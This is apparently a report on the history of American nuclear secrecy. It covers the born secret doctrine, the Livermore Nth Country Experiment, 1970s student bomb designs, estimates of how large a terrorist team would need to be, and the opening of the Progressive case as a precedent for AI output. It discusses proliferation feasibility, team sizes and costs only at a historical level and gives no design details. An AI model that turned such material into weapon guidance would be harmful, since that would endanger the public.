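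But the old version was still in circulation, and if the section was Restricted Data, the government had to recover every copy. The physicists had sent out 30 or 40 mimeographed copies of the manuscript and the seminar notes, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens write the list out from memory. Stephens was reluctant to name people who might never have opened the manuscript until he knew what would happen to them. He asked Bacher what the commission intended to do and asked him to state "definitely" which items it objected to and why. Bacher could not have answered fully without identifying the secret. He passed the matter to the security division, which asked for another set of proofs.

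Meanwhile another publisher considered taking the book but wanted the commission's approval first. Stephens did not want to ask for it, since all his trouble had come from asking the government's opinion. In December 1947 he told Bacher that the Manhattan Project had already cleared the material. The commission replied in February 1948 that it could not approve the book "in its present form", because the text appeared to depart from the agreement of July 1946 in several respects.

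The Science Press of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, published the book late in 1946, and hardly anyone noticed. Chapter 11 stops abruptly before any specifics of bomb design. In August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, the *Science News Letter* described the book as "a review of the known facts published in the literature". The authors had made the same claim in 1946, when it was provocative.

Late in 1948 the commission held a hearing on the security clearance of Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student. The allegations against him included his part in it, and Stephens had to testify that the affair had been trivial. The group had set out to show that the state could not contain physics, but the state had cut their chapter and delayed their book by two years. Wellerstein doubts that they would have won if they had refused to cooperate.

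The government finally declassified the idea of implosion in 1951. Wellerstein found that it did so to use the idea as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom it accused of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Prosecutors may have to reveal a secret in open court to show a jury that someone gave it away.

### From Bradbury's advice to a standing rule

Over the following decades the commission generally followed Bradbury's recommendation and did not comment on outsiders' work. Wellerstein points out that hardly anyone in the 1950s and 1960s dared to publish near the limits of Restricted Data, so officials seldom had to stay silent when a real secret was published.

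The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* now makes silence a legal duty, and the Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) explains what counts as a comment. An employee may read an unmarked public article that contains a secret, and may collect articles on nuclear weapons in general. An employee may not collect only articles that contain secrets, because the selection would reveal which articles contain them, and may not write a note in the margin showing that a passage is classified or correct.

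The bulletin also covers a weakness in the policy, which is that an official who answers other questions freely but says "no comment" when one comes near a secret confirms the secret. The Department of Energy therefore suggests a reply that covers a whole category, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." Employees may not tell outsiders that a document is under review, though they may tell the person who submitted it the result. An author who asks for a review can therefore find out what is sensitive by submitting a text, much as Stephens did.

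A policy of silence conflicts with the born secret doctrine, because to enforce the doctrine against a private author, the government has to break its silence and declare that the work contains Restricted Data. In the 1960s the commission's staff spent five years drafting a rule on privately generated secrets, and gave up in 1969 with the legal questions still open. According to Quist, an internal review that the Department of Energy began in 1990 recommended removing private work from the Restricted Data category altogether. The government still has the power to classify such work. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that it had last used that power in 2001.

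## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, recruited young physicists who knew almost nothing about bombs. It kept them away from its secrets and asked them for a complete design, which its own experts would then assess. The nine Pennsylvania physicists never received such an assessment from anyone with knowledge of real weapons.

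### The question Livermore asked

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts wrote about the "4th country" problem, the question of who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France tested one in 1960, the analysts switched to "Nth country" because they no longer knew how many more countries would follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has obtained most of the released papers on the experiment. Knox and Squassoni (2021) cite a Defense Department memo from the same year that predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve.

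The public still does not know who at Livermore proposed the experiment or what argument they made for it. Retellings often credit the armed forces. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) attributes it to Pentagon officials, and the *Guardian* called it a US Army project in 2003. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) corrected the *Guardian*, noting that Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and that civilian scientists managed it.

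*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes two large technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile: making fissile material and designing a weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. Its operating rules let participants assume that somebody would supply any material they wanted in any shape. This excluded procurement, manufacturing, and the politics of test bans and treaties.

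The physicists' task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". Livermore never specified the yield. It told them only to imagine a weapon that would have "a significant effect" on a small country's foreign relations even if the country had just a few.

James Frank, who edited the report and coordinated the technical side of the experiment, was a veteran Livermore weapon designer. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) transcribes a briefing in which he explained the motive. He recalled a widespread belief after the war that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on "a few pieces of paper". He said most technical people thought that passing on understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints, and at least as important, but nobody had looked very thoroughly into the minimum a designer needed.

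### Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden

David Dobson and David Pipkorn came to Livermore in the spring of 1964 on one-year research appointments and agreed to spend half their time on the experiment. Both had just finished doctorates, Dobson at Berkeley on a form of radioactivity called beta decay and Pipkorn at Illinois on the physics of solids. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium at Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965 and worked full time. He was an Army officer on active duty, which may be why the Army got credit for the experiment. Headlines about "two students" are wrong because three men took part and none was a student, although only Dobson and Selden stayed until the end. Pipkorn left the project in 1966, when he took a regular job at the laboratory.

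Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. He knew in outline that there were two ways to set off a bomb, and he remembered an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken a one-semester course from a physicist who had been at Los Alamos and spent part of one lecture reminiscing about it. As far as Selden could remember, he had never heard of implosion.

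Selden's limited knowledge of nuclear physics was a qualification, but he realized this only when he arrived and heard about the experiment. When a Livermore scientist interviewed him, he had tried to show everything he knew about the subject, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little that was.

Selden thought the most important thing he brought to the experiment was a belief about how hard or easy it would be to design a nuclear explosive, and Dobson added that he had shared it. Government reviewers deleted the words that stated the belief.

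### The rules and what they cost

The physicists could use any unclassified information they could find, provided that they identified every source. This protected the experiment's main claim, because Livermore could later trace each idea to something an outsider could have read. Selden told the journalist Dan Stober in 2003 that they went to the library, looked under the obvious subjects and kept going (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). However, they had nobody authoritative to consult when publications were wrong or unclear. People at the later briefings asked whether any document had been particularly misleading, but reviewers have withheld the answer.

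Under the born secret doctrine, the three men's design work was automatically Restricted Data. They therefore needed Q clearances, the kind required for weapon design information, to possess their own ideas, and they had to work inside the fence of a laboratory whose secrets they were supposed to avoid.

A. J. Hudgins, who wrote the operating rules, was the team's single point of contact with the laboratory, and an informal committee oversaw the work. All technical questions and answers had to be in writing because Livermore wanted to avoid what Frank called "well known security leaks", such as raised eyebrows. As Bradbury had seen in 1946, a reaction can confirm a guess. A written record removed that risk and let others check that nobody had helped. But the physicists spent a great deal of time wording requests and trying to interpret the replies. They also knew that senior weapon scientists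 would read every question. In the first year and a half they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they put off some requests and never made others.

Laboratory staff stood in for the technicians and computing groups that an Nth country would employ. When the team wanted an experiment or a large calculation, it had to state the problem exactly. The staff then supplied a result using only techniques from the open literature, and volunteered nothing more. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the traveller is driving the wrong way. This kept the experts from steering the design, but it also meant the team had to find mistakes that a colleague could have quickly pointed out.

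The ban on discussing the work with weapon designers probably hampered the team more than any other rule. Frank wrote that it deprived the three of a "vital feedback process", in which scientists explain and defend their ideas to colleagues with different training. It was also the hardest rule to keep. In July 1966 Selden heard a colleague next door drawing on a blackboard and talking about a detonation, and left his desk. When Selden later explained what he was working on, the colleague agreed to warn him in future and said that listening would probably have disqualified him. Another time, a secretary hurried round the building collecting seminar notices because somebody had distributed them before they were declassified, and the team could tell at once that the subject mattered to the laboratory.

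Dobson and Selden recorded these incidents as possible leaks. They concluded that none had helped them significantly, though readers cannot fully check this because reviewers have removed several of the entries. Dobson noticed that the remarks he recorded were informative only because he knew the speaker knew about weapons, and that they would not have counted as leaks if he had heard them outside from somebody who didn't.

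The outside incident that influenced the team most involved no secrets. Reviewers removed the description of it but left in Selden's remark that it encouraged him to think he could be "a successful impostor as a bomb designer". Dobson wrote that Selden came back more confident in their understanding of one part of the physics, which encouraged Dobson too. Beginners working alone have trouble telling whether they are right, and the added confidence seems to have mattered even though they had learned no new facts.

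### From one year to three

Livermore planned for the experiment to last one year, but it took nearly three, from May 1964 to April 1967, and about three person-years of work. Some of the delay came from the men working only part-time at the start. They also worked separately at first and duplicated one another's efforts, and they admitted that they worked hardest when the committee was about to inspect their notebooks.

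They began by choosing what kind of bomb to design, since they did not have time for more than one. A fictional "Nth Country Treasury" told them the country could afford to produce either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but not both. They chose plutonium and implosion. They thought this route had more potential for later development, and the implosion bombs of 1945 had given greater yields. They also found it "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing". In their final report they wrote that they could have submitted a gun-type uranium design much sooner.

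Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, questioned this choice in a critique of the design. They wrote that a scientist might naturally prefer the more interesting problem, but the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results. The team had cited the nation's long-term economy, but Eby and Germain doubted that anyone would ask weapon scientists to decide which fissile material was better for it. So the three years are a poor guide to how long a hurried government would need to produce some kind of paper design.

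While writing their report, the physicists divided their progress into three levels of understanding:

| Level | What the team could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| First | Explain in general terms how a fission bomb works and what the main choices are | Early in the experiment |
| Second | Put numbers to the ideas and describe a complete design | By December 1965 |
| Third | Calculate how a design would behave, and revise it accordingly | During 1966 |

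Outsiders had already reached the first level in published work on the spread of nuclear weapons. If Livermore had ended the experiment after one year, as it intended, it would have had no complete design to assess. A design existed by the end of 1965, but its designers could not yet judge it properly.

The physicists had not planned to go from the second level to the third. They wanted to finish some calculations before submitting, which they expected to take "a month or two", but the work unexpectedly changed their understanding of the whole problem. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the work would take. Even in 1966 they kept underestimating the time they needed. They decided against one request to the laboratory in order to finish sooner, but then spent considerably longer convincing themselves that their own estimates were good enough.

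The designers produced a first version of the final design in April 1966, submitted it in September and completed their report on December 14. In February 1967 they changed their prediction of the yield, which Dobson and colleagues describe as a traditional last-minute adjustment. In April the laboratory's test group gave them results from a hypothetical test, telling them to assume that somebody had exploded the device. Five countries already had the bomb, so on April 10 the committee threw a small party to celebrate "N = 6", with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

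According to Dobson and colleagues, almost half of the three person-years went into the final report and other documentation. A real programme would produce less documentation, so the design work may have taken closer to one and a half person-years. But the designers warned against simply subtracting the time spent writing, because writing had clarified their ideas.

### On the road

From 1967 to the summer of 1968, Dobson and Selden briefed cleared officials. They first tried out the talk at Livermore and the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. They then gave it to the Atomic Energy Commissioners, the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the congressional committee on atomic energy, among others. They gave the final version to the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore.

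The two took turns presenting it, like the NBC evening news anchors Chet Huntley and David Brinkley. Selden opened with a cartoon of himself working with a do-it-yourself kit and a black cat, drawn by a psychologist friend who didn't know how apt it was. He assured the audience that the laboratory's staff had been more help than the cartoon suggested. Another slide showed student protesters whose demands deserved a fresh look because "their science class has the bomb".

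Frank asked the audiences not to reveal anything secret in their questions, because Livermore wanted to keep the two men "unclassified" for further briefings. The laboratory ended their isolation in September 1968 with open discussions, a survey of current American weapon technology and a visit to the Nevada Test Site. Selden then joined Livermore's fission design group and later became chief scientist of the Air Force. Dobson left weapons work and taught physics at Beloit College.

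### Did the design work?

The public knows the result mainly from heavily censored documents and interviews given decades later. The Energy Department partly declassified Frank's report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Few people noticed the report until 2003, when Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, and Oliver Burkeman of the *Guardian* interviewed Dobson and Selden. In January 2025 the Archive published the account of the briefings, with most of its pages blank, and a State Department invitation to one of the briefings. These sources contain five statements on whether the design was any good.

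| Who | When | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden | December 1966 | The design is "credible without a test" | Their own calculations |
| Eby and Germain | 1967 | Confidence in the expected yield is "unwarranted" | Calculations with Livermore's secret computer codes |
| Robert Fulton, State Department | Late 1967 | The three achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design" | A briefing he had attended |
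| Frank | 1968 | The experiment was a success | Livermore's evaluation |
| Frank, as Dobson remembered it | 2003 | It would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima | A conversation 35 years earlier |

Reviewers removed the two statements in which Frank summed up the experiment, so its official conclusions are missing. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued from the remaining text that only the designers seemed to expect the bomb to work as planned. He called it unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He also pointed out that "the same order of magnitude" as Hiroshima can cover a very wide range, and he suspected the explosion would have been much smaller.

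The critique supports some of this, but less than Wellerstein took from it. Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the team's numbers, that the designers had little firm information on one sensitive point, and that the prediction should have been more cautious. In the text that survives, they question the size of the explosion and how sure anyone could be of it, but they don't say the bomb would have failed. Reviewers have removed the numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the disagreement was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History overstates their criticism when it writes that they had little confidence in the experiment's success.

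The 2025 release also adds evidence that Wellerstein did not have. Frank told the briefing audiences that two facts were unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Since the stated goal was a credible design with a militarily significant yield, the second fact was an official judgement, from people who had run the calculations, that the design met that goal. But it was a one-word judgement by the laboratory that had organised the exercise, and it does not show how generously the committee applied an undefined standard.

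Dobson and Selden told the journalists that they learned whether their design worked only after their last briefing, when Frank took them aside. But according to both laboratory reports, the designers received test results in 1967 and answered questions about them. Perhaps those results were part of the exercise, and Frank's remark was the first open comparison with secret calculations. Dobson and Selden may also remember the events as simpler than they were. Either way, Frank's remark, the best-known verdict on the experiment, is some of the weakest evidence about its outcome.

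On balance, the evidence suggests the design would have exploded with considerable force, though its designers could not have reliably predicted its yield. Wellerstein considers this uncertainty the main difficulty in designing a weapon after 1945, since American and Soviet designers relied on long series of nuclear tests to correct their calculations. He notes that critics raised the same objection to the student designs of the 1970s.

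The designers were willing to stand by their fission bomb without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Quotations usually omit their caution that further study might change their minds, since their understanding of thermonuclear weapons in 1966 resembled their understanding of fission weapons early in the experiment. They also wrote that China, which had tested its first bomb five months after they started, might test a thermonuclear one within about a year. China did so in June 1967.

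### What the design left out

The laboratory's C. R. Henry estimated what an Nth country would need to build five to ten weapons a year from the paper design. He described a complex of about ten buildings inside an existing ordnance factory, with some 400 operating and technical staff. Plutonium was the major expense. A reactor and the processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred more employees. Henry assumed that the country would buy whatever it could on the world market, and he did not estimate how long the plants would take to build. Most of his figures for the weapon complex are still secret.

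The three physicists' work was therefore a tiny part of the programme, since Henry's staff would do more than a hundred times as much work every year as the design team had done in total. Many of the staff would also need the tacit knowledge that the experiment had excluded by assuming that somebody could make any part.

### How far the result reaches

Nautilus and the summary of Stober's article both go beyond what Livermore tested. Nautilus concludes that a library, machined metal and electronics are enough for any country to design a bomb, and the summary credits a working bomb to three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge".

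The laboratory had chosen unusually good physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. He placed these three in the top quartile of physicists with American doctorates. Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and stricter in choosing research fellows, who were expected to have already shown that they could do independent research. The three were new to weapon design, but they knew how to learn an unfamiliar field and check a calculation.

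They also had a good technical library and some of the best computers in the world, which few governments could have matched in 1964. The computers would no longer be an advantage, because any modern desktop machine would far outperform them, as Wellerstein told Gizmodo in *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*. The quality of the answers they received was probably more important. A real country's technicians would make mistakes, misread their instruments and sometimes confidently report a wrong number. The Nth country's technicians were some of the world's most experienced weapon scientists, who had been told to give the best answers they could. These scientists did not volunteer advice, but reliable answers to well-chosen questions can save months of work.

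Other conditions made the work harder than it would be in a real programme. A government that wanted a bomb would hire more than three designers, employ them full time rather than half time, and let them talk to its engineers and learn from building and testing parts. It would probably also try to steal whatever it could. The designers thought submitting a finished design was in one way harder than preparing for a real test, because in a real project they could have made changes as results came in. Wellerstein doubted that three new graduates had enough of the necessary skills between them, but he acknowledged that a more experienced team with some engineering and chemistry might do much better.

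The net effect of these advantages and handicaps cannot be measured. Livermore ran the experiment once, with one team, and had no second team with access to secrets for comparison, so it could not determine how much of the three years was due to secrecy and how much to the difficulty of the problem. The rules for the Smyth Report were based on a hypothetical team of about fifteen scientists working for a year. Classification did not prevent three physicists from working out an entire design with a fifth of that effort, although a weapons laboratory answered their questions.

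Knowing that a bomb was possible helped the physicists a great deal. They named this as one of their two advantages over wartime Los Alamos, along with the large technical literature published since 1945. Los Alamos had more people, far more experience and the urgency of war, but it had to find out whether a bomb could work at all. After Hiroshima, no secrecy law could hide the answer. Groves made the same point in 1945, when he testified that "the big secret" was that the bomb had gone off.

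The team may also have followed the original designers more closely than it realised. Wellerstein reads the released outlines as showing that it essentially tried to reproduce the Nagasaki bomb. He told Gizmodo that he is less interested in the design itself than in whether people who start from open sources find their own route to a design or arrive at the same one. The deletions make that question impossible to answer. The department withheld the whole bibliography, and the National Security Archive has appealed against the cuts in the 2025 release, partly because reviewers may have removed information already declassified in the earlier report. The Archive accepts, however, that design information deserves special protection.

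When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two nuclear tests were fizzles. One explosion failed to knock over the tower holding the device, and observers from Los Alamos recorded the Livermore team trying to pull the tower down with a jeep. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis uses the episode to show that capable people with full access to secrets can still fail if they have never built a weapon. He adds that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer.

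Fifteen years later, three newcomers without access to secret information apparently did better, but at a different task. The first Livermore designers wanted weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos and tried new materials and techniques. The Nth country team chose a type of bomb that it knew had worked, and did not need to make it small or efficient. The finished design was too big for a missile, though an aircraft or truck could have carried it. Livermore's failures also came in desert tests of real devices, while the Nth country design was checked only by calculation. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined programme but leads to more early failures, higher costs and longer delays, none of which the experiment could show because it built nothing.

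The forecasts of the 1960s turned out too high. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the twelve the Defense Department predicted in 1963. South Africa built half a dozen bombs and then dismantled them. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers mainly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Hymans (2012) found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected, although knowledge and equipment had spread around the world. He puts much of the blame on rulers who undermined the professionalism of their own scientists and technical workers. Nobody interfered with the work of Livermore's three physicists, although their correspondence was slow and the committee would not tell them when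 they were on the wrong track.

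## Student bomb designs of the 1970s and what a paper design proves

In the 1970s, hardly anyone outside the government knew about the Livermore experiment, so the public argument over whether amateurs could design a bomb centred on students. The question had become urgent because India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and the nuclear industry planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and ship it between plants. Theodore Taylor, who had designed fission and thermonuclear weapons at Los Alamos, warned that terrorists might steal plutonium and make a bomb. John McPhee's 1974 book about Taylor, *The Curve of Binding Energy*, made the warning widely known. Two undergraduates then tried to design bombs on paper, which required no plutonium.

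### The MIT student on television

*The Plutonium Connection* (1975), an episode of the American public television science series NOVA, took up a question from Taylor. The producers had a 20-year-old undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) design a bomb from unclassified information. By the usual account, the student worked alone for about five weeks and stayed anonymous. A Swedish defence scientist reviewed the design and judged that it had a fair chance of exploding, probably with a low yield.

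Sweden had worked towards a bomb until the late 1960s but never tested one. Its experts knew more about nuclear weapons than most university physicists, but they had no test results to help them judge a student's drawings. An American weapon designer could have judged the drawings better but was not free to comment.

Bernard Feld, an MIT physicist who had helped assemble the first atomic bomb, was more confident about what may have been the same design. CCNR's *The Peaceful Atom*, a transcript from a Canadian anti-nuclear group, records a 1976 British television programme in which Taylor read a statement by Feld and endorsed it. In the statement, Feld imagines that the mayor of Boston consults him about a nuclear threat from terrorists, who have sent a crude diagram of their bomb. The diagram resembles one that an MIT student had drawn "for fun" about a year earlier, and Feld knows that the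 device "would work", inefficiently but with devastating effect. The date fits NOVA's student, though that student was working on an assignment rather than for fun. Feld was also telling a story meant to alarm people, and he was vouching for an imaginary bomb similar to the student's, not for the student's design itself.

Descriptions of *Plutonium Connection*, the NOVA programme written and produced by John Angier, made stronger claims than either man did. NOVA's archive entry opens with the statement that "It's easy to build an atom bomb from non-classified materials" and ends with the question of how easy it would be to design one. A University of Utah catalogue entry credits the student with having "developed an atomic bomb" from readily available materials. The student had only designed a bomb on paper, using readily available publications.

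### The Princeton term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He was known on campus as the football team's tiger mascot and the head of a pizza delivery business, as Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton alumni. Phillips proposed to design an atomic bomb from public sources, hoping to shame the government into guarding plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson quote his reasoning: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could."

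Dyson, who later wished that the *Los Alamos Primer* had stayed obscure, supervised the paper. He knew some weapon secrets from his government work, so he could not tell Phillips whether the design was right. Phillips found most of what he needed in publications, but accounts differ on how he settled one difficult point. Lange calls his answer a "cagey guess", while according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Similar Challenge Three Decades Later*, Phillips said he telephoned a manager at a large company and asked. Livermore's rules would have required a record of such a question.

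Dyson gave the paper an A, which was a coursework grade and didn't certify that the bomb would explode. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he wrote that the part that frightened him was Phillips's account of how he got his information, because a student had collected so much so quickly. The strongest public endorsement came from the physicist Frank Chilton, who called the design "pretty much guaranteed to work", according to IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated a Student's Paper for Designing a Nuclear Bomb*.

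Dyson and Phillips took the story to the press themselves, since the paper was meant to show that secrecy had failed and could achieve little if few people knew about it. By Lange's account, the French and the Pakistanis then telephoned to ask for a copy, and Phillips politely refused. In a later retelling by Time, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. Phillips later co-wrote a book about the affair, ran twice for Congress and founded a company that sells data to political campaigns.

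IFLScience's headline has the FBI confiscating the paper, and Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. The Harvard Crimson's *ABCs of Bombs*, an article from 1979, makes a similar claim about three undergraduates, presumably including Phillips and the MIT student. It says that they independently designed "workable" bombs and that the government simply classified the designs. (The third, from Harvard, was probably Dimitri Rotow, who became better known for finding a secret report that officials had released by mistake.)

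The classification of a design does not show that the design was correct, because information can be wrong and still be Restricted Data. Officials could have classified a design for a bomb that would never have gone off.

### Did anyone show that the designs would work?

The student papers resemble the Livermore experiment in outline, but the conditions were much looser.

| | Livermore | MIT | Princeton |
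|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Three physicists with doctorates | One undergraduate | One undergraduate |
| Time | Nearly three years | About five weeks | Several months |
| Control over outside help | Written questions and a log of possible leaks | No formal controls | No formal controls |
| Who judged the design | Weapon designers with secret computer codes | A Swedish defence scientist | Dyson, for a grade; Chilton, in the press |
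| Verdict | A success, but with too much confidence in the yield | A fair chance of exploding | An A; "pretty much guaranteed to work" |

Chilton gave the most confident verdict, though his review was one of the least thorough. Livermore's reviewers had far more information and still questioned the yield. Chilton's remark reached the public without any supporting calculation. The lack of an official rebuttal doesn't support it either, because officials do not comment on such claims. Lange remembers people at Princeton arguing for months over whether the bomb would work, which nobody there could have settled.

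The students also had little time to learn how to calculate the behavior of a finished design, a stage that took up most of 1966 at Livermore. Their designs may have been sound anyway, perhaps because they stayed close to what was already known about the bombs of 1945, but the students had little way to tell.

The students who became famous are also hard to generalise from, because a student who tried to design a bomb and got stuck would not have appeared on television, and nobody counted the failures. Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student, but he was at Princeton, had Dyson as a supervisor and was willing to telephone strangers. The press claims that the designs "would work" were therefore unsupported, though nobody has shown that they were false. The papers are better evidence of how much information was public, since an undergraduate could collect enough of it in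 a few months to worry Dyson.

### How many people would it take?

The experts who debated Taylor's warning gave estimates of the team a terrorist group would need that ranged from possibly one person to a dozen. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at Rand, compared several of them in a speech, *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977). A former weapon designer, evidently Taylor, thought a few people with the material, and "possibly one person working alone", could design and build a crude bomb within several weeks. Another expert thought it more believable that three or four people would do it in three to six months. A noted scientist told the National Council of Churches that one person could not possibly do it and that even a crude weapon would take at least six people, "highly skilled in very different technologies". Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, spoke of a dozen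 skilled people in a 1976 Harvard Crimson report, *Wilson Says Security Needed for Nuclear*.

Jenkins thought this was a fairly narrow range, because everyone accepted that people outside a government programme could do it. The difference still matters to the police, because a person working alone can keep the plan secret, while a group that needs six specialists from different fields has to find them, persuade them and trust them all not to talk.

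A month after the speech, Congress received *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) from its Office of Technology Assessment. The study put the minimum team at two people: one who could search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and a jack-of-all-trades technician. Neither would need to have seen anything classified. Such a group "could possibly" design and build a crude device if it had the fissile material, and the study saw "a clear possibility" that a clever and competent group would get a significant explosion. But the group probably could not predict the yield accurately, the device might fail completely through a design or construction error, and a careless member might be killed.

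The study's estimate was much higher for a government that wanted reliable and predictable yields without a nuclear test. It assumed more than a dozen well-trained people with experience in several fields, about two years of work, and existing scientific and technical facilities. Experts therefore disagreed partly because they had different bombs in mind. A group willing to accept a serious chance of failure needs fewer people than a government that intends to rely on its weapon.

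In 1987 five weapon specialists, including Taylor and J. Carson Mark, a Los Alamos veteran, published *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* They thought a sophisticated device was beyond a "fly-by-night terrorist group" but possible for a team with the support of a state. They did not rule out a crude device if the group included the right people. They are often cited as sceptics because they stressed how many separate skills the work demands and how dangerous it is to those doing it. *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a collection of quotations for student debaters, cites them this way, but the passage it quotes is about sophisticated devices.

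There were not really two camps in this debate. Mark had chaired the task force on nuclear weapons that helped the Office of Technology Assessment with its 1977 study, and Taylor was a member. So was Robert Selden, one of the three physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, who knew firsthand what outsiders could learn from a library. The study's advisory panel included Henry Smyth, whose 1945 report had started the argument over public knowledge.

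The 1977 and 1987 studies agree on most technical points. A group would first need fissile material in a usable form. With it, a small and competent group might make a crude device that explodes, but the device would be unreliable and the work could kill the builders. Taylor, who co-wrote the 1987 paper, had always made his warning conditional on stolen material. The main disagreement was over how likely it was that people with all the necessary skills would come together, stay hidden and get everything right, and a better design on paper could not settle that.

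### From a drawing to a device

A paper design can show that its author found the published physics, understood it and turned it into a coherent design. If experts with test data check it, as they did at Livermore, it can also show that a device built exactly as drawn would probably explode. The MIT and Princeton papers never had a check of that quality, so they show that the students could apply the physics, but not whether their bombs would have exploded.

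Neither sort of paper tests whether anyone can make the device. In his post on the Livermore experiment, Wellerstein considers designing a bomb trivial compared with producing the fissile material and making the parts. Any part a workshop makes will differ somewhat from the design, and somebody has to measure the error and decide whether it matters. Mark and his colleagues noted that such work is described in published sources but is unlikely to go smoothly for people who have never done it. Livermore's rules assumed that a lack of this tacit knowledge would not be an obstacle. Mistakes are also more serious in a workshop, because a group with a small stolen supply might ruin its only material, whereas a student can redo a calculation.

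Later assessments have mostly kept to these terms. Gunnar Arbman, head scientist at Sweden's defence research agency, said that getting the material was the hardest part and that making a weapon afterwards "wouldn't be too hard" (The Baltic Times, *Stop worrying, learn to love the bomb*, 2004). Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, wrote that an attack was potentially within reach of a well-organised and sophisticated group, but would perhaps be one of the hardest missions such a group could attempt. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two books about the danger, argues that both greatly exaggerate the threat of terrorists building a bomb from scratch, but does not dismiss it. Arbman's view is the hardest to reconcile with the warnings of 1987, because he says little about the stage at which Mark and his colleagues expected most of the trouble.

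A paper design also doesn't show whether anyone wants to build the bomb. Jenkins found no evidence that any terrorist or criminal group had tried to acquire material for a bomb. Of 288 recorded threats and violent incidents at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975, 240 were bomb threats, and most of the rest were minor. He thought terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", and ranked a working bomb as the least likely form of nuclear terrorism.

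Jenkins took hoaxes more seriously, because a well-publicised one could frighten people as much as a real weapon if nobody could tell the difference. A student's drawing might be good enough for a hoax even if the bomb would not work. The terrorists in Feld's story send the mayor of Boston only a crude diagram and a list of demands. The mayor has to take them seriously because he already knows plutonium is missing from government stocks.

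## The Progressive case and the legal status of AI output

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered The Progressive, a small political magazine, not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Under the born secret doctrine, the government had to show only that the article contained Restricted Data, not that anyone had leaked a secret to the author. No other American court has directly ruled on the doctrine. Lawyers now study the case to work out whether the government could treat a language model's answer, or the model itself, as a nuclear secret.

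### How Howard Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive*, a monthly published in Madison, Wisconsin, had a circulation of about 40,000 and had campaigned against the nuclear arms race for years. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy. Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses, served in the Air Force during the Vietnam War, and worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) gives the fullest account of what followed. Its writers were four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago that does not design weapons. They also took part in the events, reviewing Morland's draft and later giving evidence on his side.

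Morland spent six months on the work. He read what he could find, including the *Congressional Record*, visited weapon factories and museums, and interviewed Department of Energy officials. He also consulted two of the Argonne physicists, Alexander DeVolpi and Theodore Postol. Neither had access to secrets about thermonuclear weapons at the time, so they were free to tell him which of his ideas seemed plausible.

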